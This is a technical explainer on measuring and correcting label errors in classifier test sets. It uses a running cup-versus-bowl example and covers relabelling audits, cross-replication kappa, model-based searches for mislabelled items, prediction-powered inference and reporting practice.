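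Some of the 48 changes could come from a different rule, but others could come from mistakes in the official labels or from photos so blurred that anyone might choose either class. To help tell these causes apart, the shop asks the original pool to label the same photos again.

| | Original pool repeats the official label | Original pool changes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agree with the official label | 340 | 12 | 352 |
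| Staff disagree with it | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Total | 368 | 32 | 400 |

On 20 of the 48 photos, even the original pool no longer gives the official label, so the change can be explained without a difference between the pools. Some of the remaining 28 are probably noise too, although they look like cases where the shop follows a different rule. If half of each pool would call a blurred photo a cup, the original pool has an even chance of repeating its first label. When it does and the staff choose the other label, the photo is counted among the 28.

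The 12 photos in the top row show how common this is. If both pools followed the same rule with equal care, their new labels would be interchangeable, so photos on which only the staff changed the label would be about as common as photos on which only the original pool did. So about 12 of the 28 are probably noise, which leaves 16, or 4% of the sample. Subtracting the original pool's rate of disagreement with the official labels (8%) from the staff's rate (12%) gives the same result.

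The standard error formula for comparing two groups' labels also applies here. With x = 28 and y = 12, it gives 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 7%. The shop can be fairly confident that the rules differ, but the difference could affect anywhere from about 4 to 28 photos in 400.

The estimate of 16 can also be wrong in ways that a larger sample wouldn't fix. If the staff are more careless than the original pool, their slips add to the 28. If the original pool's habits have changed since it made the official labels, some real changes of rule count as noise. And if the original pool is split evenly over tea bowls while the staff always call them bowls, the comparison misses the difference. The official label on a tea bowl is then "cup" half the time, so the staff's labels and the original pool's new labels each disagree with it half the time.

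Collecting several labels per photo from each pool solves this last problem. The auditor can then use the earlier formula, which subtracts the average disagreement within the pools from the disagreement between them. For these tea bowls, two people from different pools disagree 50% of the time. Two members of the original pool also disagree 50% of the time, but two members of staff never do, so the average within pools is 25%. Subtracting this from 50% leaves 25 points, which shows that the staff follow a different rule from the original pool.

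The second labelling should combine votes in the same way as the first, because a single person's label changes more often than a majority of three. For this comparison, the staff's label should also use the same number of votes. Other members of the original pool are a better choice for the relabelling than the people who gave the first labels. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), mention people who had marked metaphors in a text and withdrew some of their own marks when they looked again four to eight weeks later. Asking the same people again measures this kind of inconsistency, but it leaves out what Chew and colleagues call labeller tendency, the stable differences between members of one pool. Those differences would then look like differences between pools.

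The table by class shows where the rules differ:

| Official label | Photos | Labels the staff change | Labels the original pool changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 200 | 35 (17.5%) | 17 (8.5%) |
| Bowl | 200 | 13 (6.5%) | 15 (7.5%) |

For bowls, the staff change labels about as often as the original pool does. For cups, they do so twice as often, so the shop should look through those 35 photos to find out what they have in common.

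### Cross-replication reliability

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, turned the comparison of agreement between and within pools into a coefficient. It extends Cohen's kappa to pairs of labels in which one label comes from each pool. They call it cross-kappa:

κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement between pools / expected disagreement between pools)

The observed disagreement is the share of such pairs that differ when both labels are for the same item. The expected disagreement is the share that would differ if the two labels came from items picked at random. Cross-kappa is 1 when everyone in both pools agrees and about 0 when labels from one pool give no information about labels from the other.

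A low cross-kappa could mean that the pools follow different rules or only that people disagree within each pool. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the agreement within the pools:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ within pool 1 × κ within pool 2)

If one pool's labelling perfectly replicates the other's, cross-kappa is as high as the agreement within each pool, and the normalised value is 1.

In the following example, two people from each pool label ten photos:

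| Photos | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pairs that differ between pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mugs | cup, cup | cup, cup | 0 of 4 per photo |
| 3 salad bowls | bowl, bowl | bowl, bowl | 0 of 4 per photo |
| 1 tea bowl | cup, cup | bowl, bowl | 4 of 4 |
| 1 blurred photo | cup, cup | cup, bowl | 2 of 4 |
| 1 blurred photo | cup, bowl | bowl, bowl | 2 of 4 |

Eight of the 40 pairs differ, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. "Cup" makes up 65% of pool 1's labels and 45% of pool 2's, so the expected disagreement is 0.65 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.515. Cross-kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.515 = 0.61. Within each pool, the two people disagree on one photo, so kappa is 0.78 for pool 1 and 0.80 for pool 2. The normalised value is 0.61/√(0.78 × 0.80), or 0.77. If pool 2 had also called the tea bowl a cup, cross-kappa would be 0.79 and the normalised value 1.00, even though people would still disagree about the blurred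 photos.

Wong and colleagues applied the method to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. People in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched the same videos and chose from the same 30 emotions, plus "unsure".

| Emotion | Cities | Agreement within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
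| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

People in different cities agree about sadness almost as often as people in the same city do. Awe has a very low cross-kappa, but mainly because people in the same city hardly agree about it either. For contentment, labellers in Kuala Lumpur agree well with one another but not at all with those in Mexico City, and someone who saw only the agreement within each city would not suspect a problem. As with the experts' and novices' ratings of arguments, a match this poor is also a reason to check for mixed-up data.

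The normalised value is unreliable when agreement within the pools is low. For awe, it is 0.08 divided by 0.12, so an error of 0.03 in cross-kappa would move it by 0.25. Wong and colleagues attribute their slightly negative values to estimation error, so errors of that size do happen. They suggest resampling the data to get an interval.

They also suggest directly comparing agreement within the two pools. If crowd workers agree with one another much more than trusted experts do, their instructions may be too simple, or they may be copying from each other. If they agree much less, the instructions may be vague or some workers may be unqualified.

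Cross-kappa can't replace the table of changed labels. Like Cohen's kappa in the original crockery example, it can be high even when the disputed items shift an error rate by several percentage points.

### Matching class frequencies

Comparing how often two pools use each class is much easier than relabelling, but pools with the same totals can follow different rules. Suppose the official labels for 400 photos are 200 cups and 200 bowls. The shop's staff change the labels of 20 tea bowls from "cup" to "bowl" and 20 handled soup bowls from "bowl" to "cup". Their totals are still 200 and 200, but 10% of the labels have changed, so a classifier that follows the staff's rule perfectly would have a 10% error rate against the official labels.

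Matching the share of people who accept each label has the same weakness. ImageNetV2 used this method, which was meant to keep its new photos comparable with the old ones, but Wong and colleagues point out that it doesn't control for the effect of a new labelling platform. Two pools of labellers might each accept the label "cup" for 70% of the photos in a class but reject different photos. Having both pools label the same items would reveal this, so anyone extending an old test set can have the new pool label some of the old items alongside the new ones.

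### More items or more labellers

An auditor with money for 800 staff labels could collect one label for each of 800 photos or five labels for each of 160. Labelling more photos gives a more precise estimate of the average share of labels that staff would reject, because a second judgement of the same photo adds no information about other photos. Suppose the share is 12%, and half of the variance comes from the photo and half from who looks at it. The standard error is then 1.1 points for 800 photos with one label each, 1.4 points for 400 with two, and 2.0 points for 160 with five.

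Studies that compare systems by human ratings have found something similar. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings from one rating per document were consistently more stable than rankings from two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best split between items and ratings per item depends on the measure. More items helped most when the measure counted the items on which each of two models came closer to people's ratings, while more ratings per item helped most when it was the average distance from people's ratings, because that requires a precise estimate of each item's average rating.

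An audit that collects one label per item can't measure how much the members of a pool disagree with one another, so it can't distinguish divided opinion within the pool from a different labelling rule. It also can't detect labels that match by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate the number of chance matches using a model in which people always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. If two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900 (a kappa of 0.8), the 100 disagreements imply about 200 hard items, because two coin tosses match half the time. Roughly 100 of the 900 agreed labels therefore matched by chance, and the number could be as high as 125. Adding a third person removes about half of these chance matches.

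Each additional labeller tends to help less. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated labellers drawing boxes around objects in images. Agreement scores rose steeply with the first few labellers but improved little beyond six to eight. Scores fell when the labellers followed different conventions.

The number of people who relabel the sample also matters, because 20 ratings from one person contain less information than 20 ratings from different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between an ideal model and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. In one dataset, people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. When the simulation treated every rating as independent, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When it kept each batch with the people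 who had rated it, 2,500 were needed.

The shop could sensibly start with 400 photos, collecting three labels per photo from the staff and three from the original pool. If that costs too much, it could collect one label per photo from each pool, then two more from each pool on a random 100 of the photos. This would still show how much people within each pool disagree. Either way, the shop should spread the work over many people.

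### Searching for suspicious labels

Checking a random sample is a slow way to repair a test set because most of the labels are correct. If 3% are wrong, checking 400 items turns up about 12 errors. A targeted search picks out the items most likely to be mislabelled and sends only those to people to check. Northcutt and colleagues used one such method, confident learning, to find label errors in ten datasets.

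Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models to search for label errors. They estimate that labels from language models are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than labels from people. They drew 160 random examples from each of four datasets whose labels record whether a text is consistent with its source, such as whether a summary is true to an article. An ensemble of four models, each with four prompts, labelled the examples by choosing the class with the highest average probability.

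| Dataset | Ensemble disagrees with the official label | Official label wrong, according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Two of the researchers served as the experts. They saw neither the official label nor the ensemble's, and they discussed the cases where they disagreed with each other. They sided with the ensemble in slightly under half of its disagreements with the official labels, but in more than two-thirds of those where its confidence was above 95%. The ensemble's confidence is therefore useful for deciding which disagreements to check first.

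The experts looked only at examples on which the ensemble and the official label disagreed. If both gave the same wrong label, the error stayed in the data, so the shares in the last column are probably too low even though the examples were a random sample. The method also favours the ensemble, because official labels that it had matched were left unchanged, and correcting the others could raise its accuracy but never lower it. The accuracy of GPT-4, one of the four models, rose from 73% to 83%. Much of that gain may be real, but checking some of the agreed examples would show whether some of GPT-4's answers had also been counted as correct because they matched wrong labels.

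Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models. Most of the items ask which of several chatbot responses is best or which answer to a maths question is right. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Land and Bikel's version gives the probability that a model of ability θ matches the official answer:

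P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the official answer with a probability near c, and the strongest with a probability near d. For a well-labelled item, d should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the curve with d at 0 fitted better.

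This flagged 874 of 19,164 items. GPT-5.4, given other models' arguments for and against each label, classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the other 18,290. The search was efficient, but it missed more than two-fifths of the items that GPT-5.4 classed this way, about 550 of 1,260.

A simpler search, which ranked items by how often the ten strongest models missed the official answer, did nearly as well as item response theory. Excluding subjective items, 91.5% of its top 200 items had wrong labels, compared with 95% for item response theory. With only seven models, the simpler search did slightly better.

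This kind of search flags some correct labels. On a hard question, weak models may guess while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern of answers as a wrong label. Land and Bikel found this pattern in six of 165 expert-written science questions, whose labels they had assumed to be correct. They describe the flagged items as a queue for review, and an auditor should treat them that way.

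The flagged items can also reveal that a model has learned a benchmark's mistakes. On preference questions, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. In either case, its measured error on those items is too low.

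### What searches miss

Every search of this kind looks for labels that differ from models' answers, but users may disagree with different labels. If the official labels and all 114 models call tea bowls "bowl" but a shop's customers call them cups, the models' answers won't reveal the problem. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items can't show which models are stronger. On most of them, that answer matched the official label, so any error in the label went unnoticed. On 27 other items, none of the models matched the label. Land and Bikel read those and judged 22 labels wrong and 5 a matter of taste.

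Using another language model as the judge doesn't remove shared mistakes. GPT-5.4 was itself one of the 114 models. Leaving it out barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that all the models may share a bias. When a model has learned the official labellers' habits, the search can miss most of the wrong labels, as it did on the scanned tobacco documents, where confident learning found less than a quarter of them. Good results on artificial errors are little reassurance, because Penquitt and colleagues found that methods that had worked well on errors added at random struggled with the real ones in their photo collections.

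A search alone can't estimate the share of wrong labels, because the result depends on how many items it flags and how many errors it misses. Checking a random sample of the unflagged items as well fixes this. Suppose a search flags 500 of 10,000 items and the shop's staff reject 400 of those labels. The staff then check 300 random items from the other 9,500 and reject 12 labels, or 4%. That implies about 380 more rejected labels among the unflagged items, for a total of 780, or 7.8% of the test set. Counting only the flagged items would have given 4%. With only 12 rejections in the random sample, the total could be from about 6% to 10.5%, so most of any extra checking should go to unflagged items. The staff shouldn't know which items the search flagged, because a flag hints that the label is wrong.

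## Correcting and reporting the error rate

The shop's staff have relabelled 400 photos from the new crockery test set and rejected 48 of the official labels. Suppose the full set has 100,000 photos and the classifier's measured error on it is 12%. To estimate the deployment error, the shop looks up the classifier's predictions for the 48 disputed photos. The classifier chose the staff's label on 30, the official label on 14, and another class, such as "jug", on 4.

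### Subtracting the difference

By the bias identity, the measured error in the sample is 4 percentage points higher than the deployment error, since (30 − 14)/400 = 4%. The 4 "jug" answers count as errors under both labels, so they cancel out. If the sample is typical of the full set, the deployment error on the full set is about 12% − 4% = 8%.

The standard error formula for comparing two groups' labels, with x = 30 and y = 14, gives 1.6 points. The difference is therefore 4 points, plus or minus 3.2, and the deployment error is probably between 4.8% and 11.2%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take a much larger sample:

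n = (1.96 / 0.01)² × (0.11 − 0.04²) ≈ 4,200 photos

Here 0.11 is the share of photos (44 of 400) on which the answer counts as an error under one label but not under the other.

The shop doesn't need to know why the labels differ, since the subtraction works the same way for mistakes and for different labeling rules. But the 400 photos must be chosen at random, not because their labels looked suspicious. The staff's own mistakes also raise the measured error rate. If they randomly mislabel 1% of the photos, the 8% is almost one percentage point too high.

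The 4-point correction applies only to this classifier. The shop can reuse the staff's labels to calculate a correction for another classifier, unless that classifier's developers have already used those labels to improve it. A tester who also drops unclear items should estimate both changes together, because the sum of separate corrections may not equal the combined change, as happened with the scanned tobacco documents.

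### Prediction-powered inference

The subtraction can be less precise than ignoring the official labels. Suppose the measured error in the sample is also 12%, or 48 photos. Of these, 30 are errors only by the official labels, so 18 are errors by both sets of labels. Adding the 14 that are errors only by the staff's labels gives 32 deployment errors, or 8%. This estimate requires only the staff's labels, and its margin is 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the subtraction.

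Subtracting the difference adds noise from the disputed photos, and here they outnumber the classifier's deployment errors. A compromise is to use the official labels with less weight:

estimate = deployment error in sample + λ × (measured error in full set − measured error in sample)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the official labels, and setting λ = 1 applies the full subtraction. If the sample happened to contain too many hard photos, its measured error might be 14% and its deployment error 10%. The full subtraction would lower the estimate from 10% to 8%, while λ = 1/3 would lower it to 9.3%.

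Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It combines a small set of trusted labels with predictions for a much larger set. Here, the official labels serve as the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. With a suitable λ, its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the trusted labels alone.

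For a very large test set, the best λ is the covariance between the two kinds of error divided by the variance of the measured error. In the shop's sample, the share of photos that are errors by both labels is 0.045, so this λ is (0.045 − 0.12 × 0.08) / (0.12 × 0.88), or 0.34.

| Estimate | λ | 95% margin with 400 photos | Photos needed for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's labels only | 0 | 2.7 points | 2,800 |
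| Best weight | 0.34 | 2.4 points | 2,400 |
| Full subtraction | 1 | 3.2 points | 4,200 |

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures the benefit as an effective sample size, which is the number of trusted labels that would give the same margin on their own. The shop's 400 photos have an effective sample size of about 480 with the best weight but only about 270 with the full subtraction. The gain is much larger when a model makes many errors and the labels rarely differ. If the deployment error were 30% and the two labels differed on only 3% of the photos, the full subtraction would give 400 photos an effective sample size of about 2,800.

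Researchers now use the method to evaluate language models. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a setting in which experts rate a small number of a model's responses and another model rates a large number. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next. Most previous work assumed that testers chose the comparisons without looking at earlier results.

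A tester can plan the number of trusted labels with the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions are uninformative. The usual intervals assume the tester fixed the sample size in advance, so a shop that keeps relabelling photos until the interval looks good can't rely on it. For small samples, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests resampling the data instead of using the normal approximation.

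### Estimating labellers' errors from their disagreements

A tester with no trusted labels can try to work out how reliable each labeller is from the disagreements between them. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979 for doctors who record different findings about the same patients. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* traces much of the later work back to them. The method treats the true label as unknown and gives each labeller a labelling matrix. It usually starts from the majority labels and repeats two steps until the results settle:

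1. Estimate each labeller's matrix, using the current probabilities of the true labels.
2. Recalculate those probabilities, giving more weight to labellers who seem reliable.

A simple case shows how disagreements can reveal error rates. Suppose there are two classes, each labeller is equally likely to mislabel either class, and all mistakes are independent. If labellers i and j have error rates eᵢ and eⱼ and disagree on a share Dᵢⱼ of the items, then

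1 − 2Dᵢⱼ = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ)

A classifier can take the place of a third labeller. If it has an error rate E and the two human labellers are numbered 1 and 2, the three disagreement rates give

(1 − 2E)² = (1 − 2D₁)(1 − 2D₂) / (1 − 2D₁₂)

where D₁ and D₂ are the classifier's disagreement rates with the two people. Suppose the people disagree with each other on 18% of the photos and the classifier disagrees with each of them on 14%. The formula gives (0.72 × 0.72)/0.64 = 0.81, so E is 5%. The classifier is twice as accurate as the people, whose error rates come out at 10%.

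*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* applies the idea to testing. Assuming the labellers' error patterns are known, it calculates the classifier's most likely accuracy, with a range, without first choosing one label per item. The labellers' mistakes may be correlated, as long as the tester knows how they are correlated. The paper's experiments confirm that several mediocre labellers can be as informative as one expert.

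The same work describes an early use of Dawid and Skene's method on radar images of Venus, where nobody could check whether a shape was a volcano. Researchers trained a classifier on labels that two scientists had agreed on, then tested it against labels estimated from all the scientists' answers. If the scientists tended to make the same mistake, such as taking some other feature for a volcano, the classifier could have learned it, and the test would not have counted it as an error.

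### What happens when labellers share a bias

Suppose 6% of the shop's photos show tea bowls, which both human labellers always call cups, and all error rates on the other photos are as before. The table shows what the formula gives for two classifiers that differ only on tea bowls.

| Classifier's answer for tea bowls | Disagreement with each person | Estimated error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
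| "Bowl", like the shop's staff | 19.2% | 12.1% | 4.7% |
| "Cup", like the two labellers | 13.2% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

The formula ranks the classifiers in the wrong order, and the data wouldn't reveal the problem. With three labellers and two classes, the full model has seven unknowns (two error rates per labeller and one class frequency) and only seven independent label frequencies to fit, so it can fit the data perfectly even when its assumptions are wrong. A fourth labeller can reveal some shared mistakes, but not one that all four make.

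A sample of deployment labels gives a better check. Suppose two members of the original pool each call 10% of the staff's bowls "cup". If their mistakes were independent, they would both do so on 1% of the bowls. If the overlap is 7%, they share a rule or find the same photos difficult.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the independence assumption by asking language models the same question repeatedly. Seven models judged whether responses to 250 reasoning questions matched the reference answers, judging each response ten times and using three different prompts. On the 150 questions from the easier part of the benchmark, ten judgements contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

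A model that assumed independence counted this consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, and its 95% intervals for the share of wrong responses accepted never included the figure based on human labels. Adding a term for the correlation raised coverage to 90% on the easier part, but that version generally needs at least five judgements per item. When a tester has a random sample of trusted labels and needs only an overall rate, as in the shop's case, Zhang and Martinez recommend methods such as prediction-powered inference because they rely on fewer assumptions.

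Another approach gives bounds instead of a single estimate. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) show in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that, under certain assumptions, a model's agreement with the combined human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. The main assumption is that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. A classifier that has learned the official pool's rule for tea bowls breaks this assumption. In the reversed crockery case, it agrees with 96% of the official labels but only 90% of the staff's, so the supposed lower bound is 6 points too high.

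Shared mistakes also distort checks of a classifier's confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, 10% of the photos to which it gives a 10% chance of being cups really are cups. In the original crockery test set, 60 of the 560 bowls were labelled "cup". If such mistakes were equally common at every level of confidence, 19.6% of the photos given a 10% chance of being cups would be labelled "cup", and a well-calibrated classifier would seem too sure that they were bowls. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) presents a method that can reverse this distortion when the labellers' error rates don't depend on the classifier's confidence. But if the classifier is sure that tea bowls are bowls, the mislabelled photos are all ones to which it gives a very low chance of being cups, and the correction fails.

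### Comparing a model with labellers who share no items

An error rate of 8% may be poor if the staff always agree with one another, but it may be as good as a colleague's if they often disagree. *AltRA-Test* measures whether a model's labels fit in with people's labels as well as another person's would. Older tests of this kind need the same people to label every item, which ruled out 11 of the 20 datasets in the study. AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from different people each time. It works as follows:

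1. Draw items at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Pick three human labels for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. Allow a small loss, by default 10% of the gap between the human alpha and 1.
5. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if alpha stays within the allowed loss in at least 95% of the draws.

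If the human alpha is 0.60, the allowed loss is 0.04, so the model has to keep alpha above 0.56.

In simulations with known correct labels, models that made fewer mistakes than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Models that made more mistakes than the people passed less than 5% of the time overall. The results hardly changed when each person labelled only one item. With only two classes, however, the better models passed 82% of the time with 200 items, so a two-class test, such as cups against bowls, needs more than 200 items.

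On real data, 18 language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt, though some of the increase may be luck, because each had up to five attempts. CIFAR-10H, the collection of small photos with about 50 votes each, also has original labels that can serve as a standard. By that standard, nine of the 45 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did.

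Passing the test is weak evidence when the human labellers hardly agree. Models that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1, so the study recommends using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by agreeing with the majority. Four models passed on a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx labellers. Those failures could reflect a real difference or too little data, because a model fails in a group unless the data show that it is good enough there.

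Shared bias remains a limitation, as in every test that relies on human labels. In the study's simulation of shared bias, people still gave the correct label at least half the time. If they all called tea bowls cups, a classifier that made the same mistake would score better than one that labeled the bowls correctly.

### Error rates and rankings

Label errors matter less for comparing models than for estimating how often each one fails, as long as the errors affect the models about equally. Chambon and colleagues tested this on BigO(Bench), where about 16% of the running-time labels differ from human labels. In one task, models read a program and predict how its running time grows. When the researchers randomly changed 15% of the labels, all ten models lost between 13.7% and 14.3% of their scores, so a score of 40 would fall to about 34. The models' ranking did not change.

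All the models were scored against the same changed labels, so most of the effect cancelled out when comparing them. The standard deviation of the gap between two models was 0.57 points, but would have been 1.52 if each model had been scored with its own set of label errors. A 16% label error rate therefore creates far less than 16 points of uncertainty about the gap between two models.

The cancellation was weaker when the label changes matched one model's typical mistakes. In a similar task on memory use, Chambon and colleagues changed some labels to the next slower rate of memory growth. The score of Llama 4 Scout, which often underestimated memory use, rose by 5.0% in relative terms, while Qwen3 32B's fell by 6.7%. The gap between them shrank from 10.3 points to about 5.2, and 9 of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

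These simulations changed labels regardless of each program's content. Real mismatches may be concentrated in programs that run faster than their code suggests, which would penalise models that read code as a person does. The comparison also included no models trained on labels from the benchmark's measuring tool. The benchmark provides such training data, and a model trained on it could learn the tool's quirks and gain an advantage over the others.

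The shop would face this problem if it compared its classifier with a rival trained on the official pool's labels. Suppose the rival's measured error is 9%, 3 points lower than that of the shop's classifier. On the 48 disputed photos, the rival gives the staff's label on 8, the official label on 38 and another class on 2. Its correction is (8 − 38)/400, or −7.5 points. Subtracting this from 9% gives an estimated deployment error of 16.5%, compared with 8% for the shop's classifier.

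The shop should calculate an interval for this gap directly, because both classifiers were tested on the same photos. Suppose, by the staff's labels, the rival alone misclassifies 52 photos and the shop's classifier alone misclassifies 18. The formula for paired differences then gives a gap of 8.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 12.5. The official ranking is therefore very probably wrong for this shop.

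### What to report

A published error rate should come with enough detail for a reader to judge whether it applies to them. The shop's report might look like this, with invented details for the labelling:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Training labels | A contractor's team, January 2025. No written rule, but pieces without handles usually went under "bowl". |
| Official labels | 100,000 studio photos, May 2025. Majority of three crowd workers, who chose the name they would use at home. |
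| Deployment labels | 400 of those photos, October 2026. Majority of three shop staff, who followed the shop's filing rules and saw neither the official labels nor the classifier's answers. |
| Sampling | Random, with 200 photos from each official class. The full set has equal numbers of both. No photos left out. |
| Disputed share | 48 of 400, or 12% (95% interval 9% to 15%). |
| Original pool's second labelling | Changed 32 of the 400 labels, or 8%. About 4 points of the disputed share (1 to 7) therefore seem to come from different rules. |
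| Classifier's answers on disputed photos | Staff's label 30, official label 14, another class 4. |
| Error by official labels | 12.0% on the full set. |
| Error by staff's labels | 8.0% (95% interval 5.6% to 10.4%), from prediction-powered inference with λ = 0.34. |
| Known limits | All the photos are studio shots. The shop's own photos may be dimmer, and customers may use different names from staff. |

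If there is room for only one sentence, it should give both figures: "The classifier disagrees with our staff on about 8% of test photos (95% interval 5.6% to 10.4%) and with the official labels on 12%."

The shop should also publish the classifier's answers and each person's labels under an anonymous code. Another shop that files tea bowls under cups could then relabel the same 400 photos and calculate an error rate against its own labels without running the classifier.
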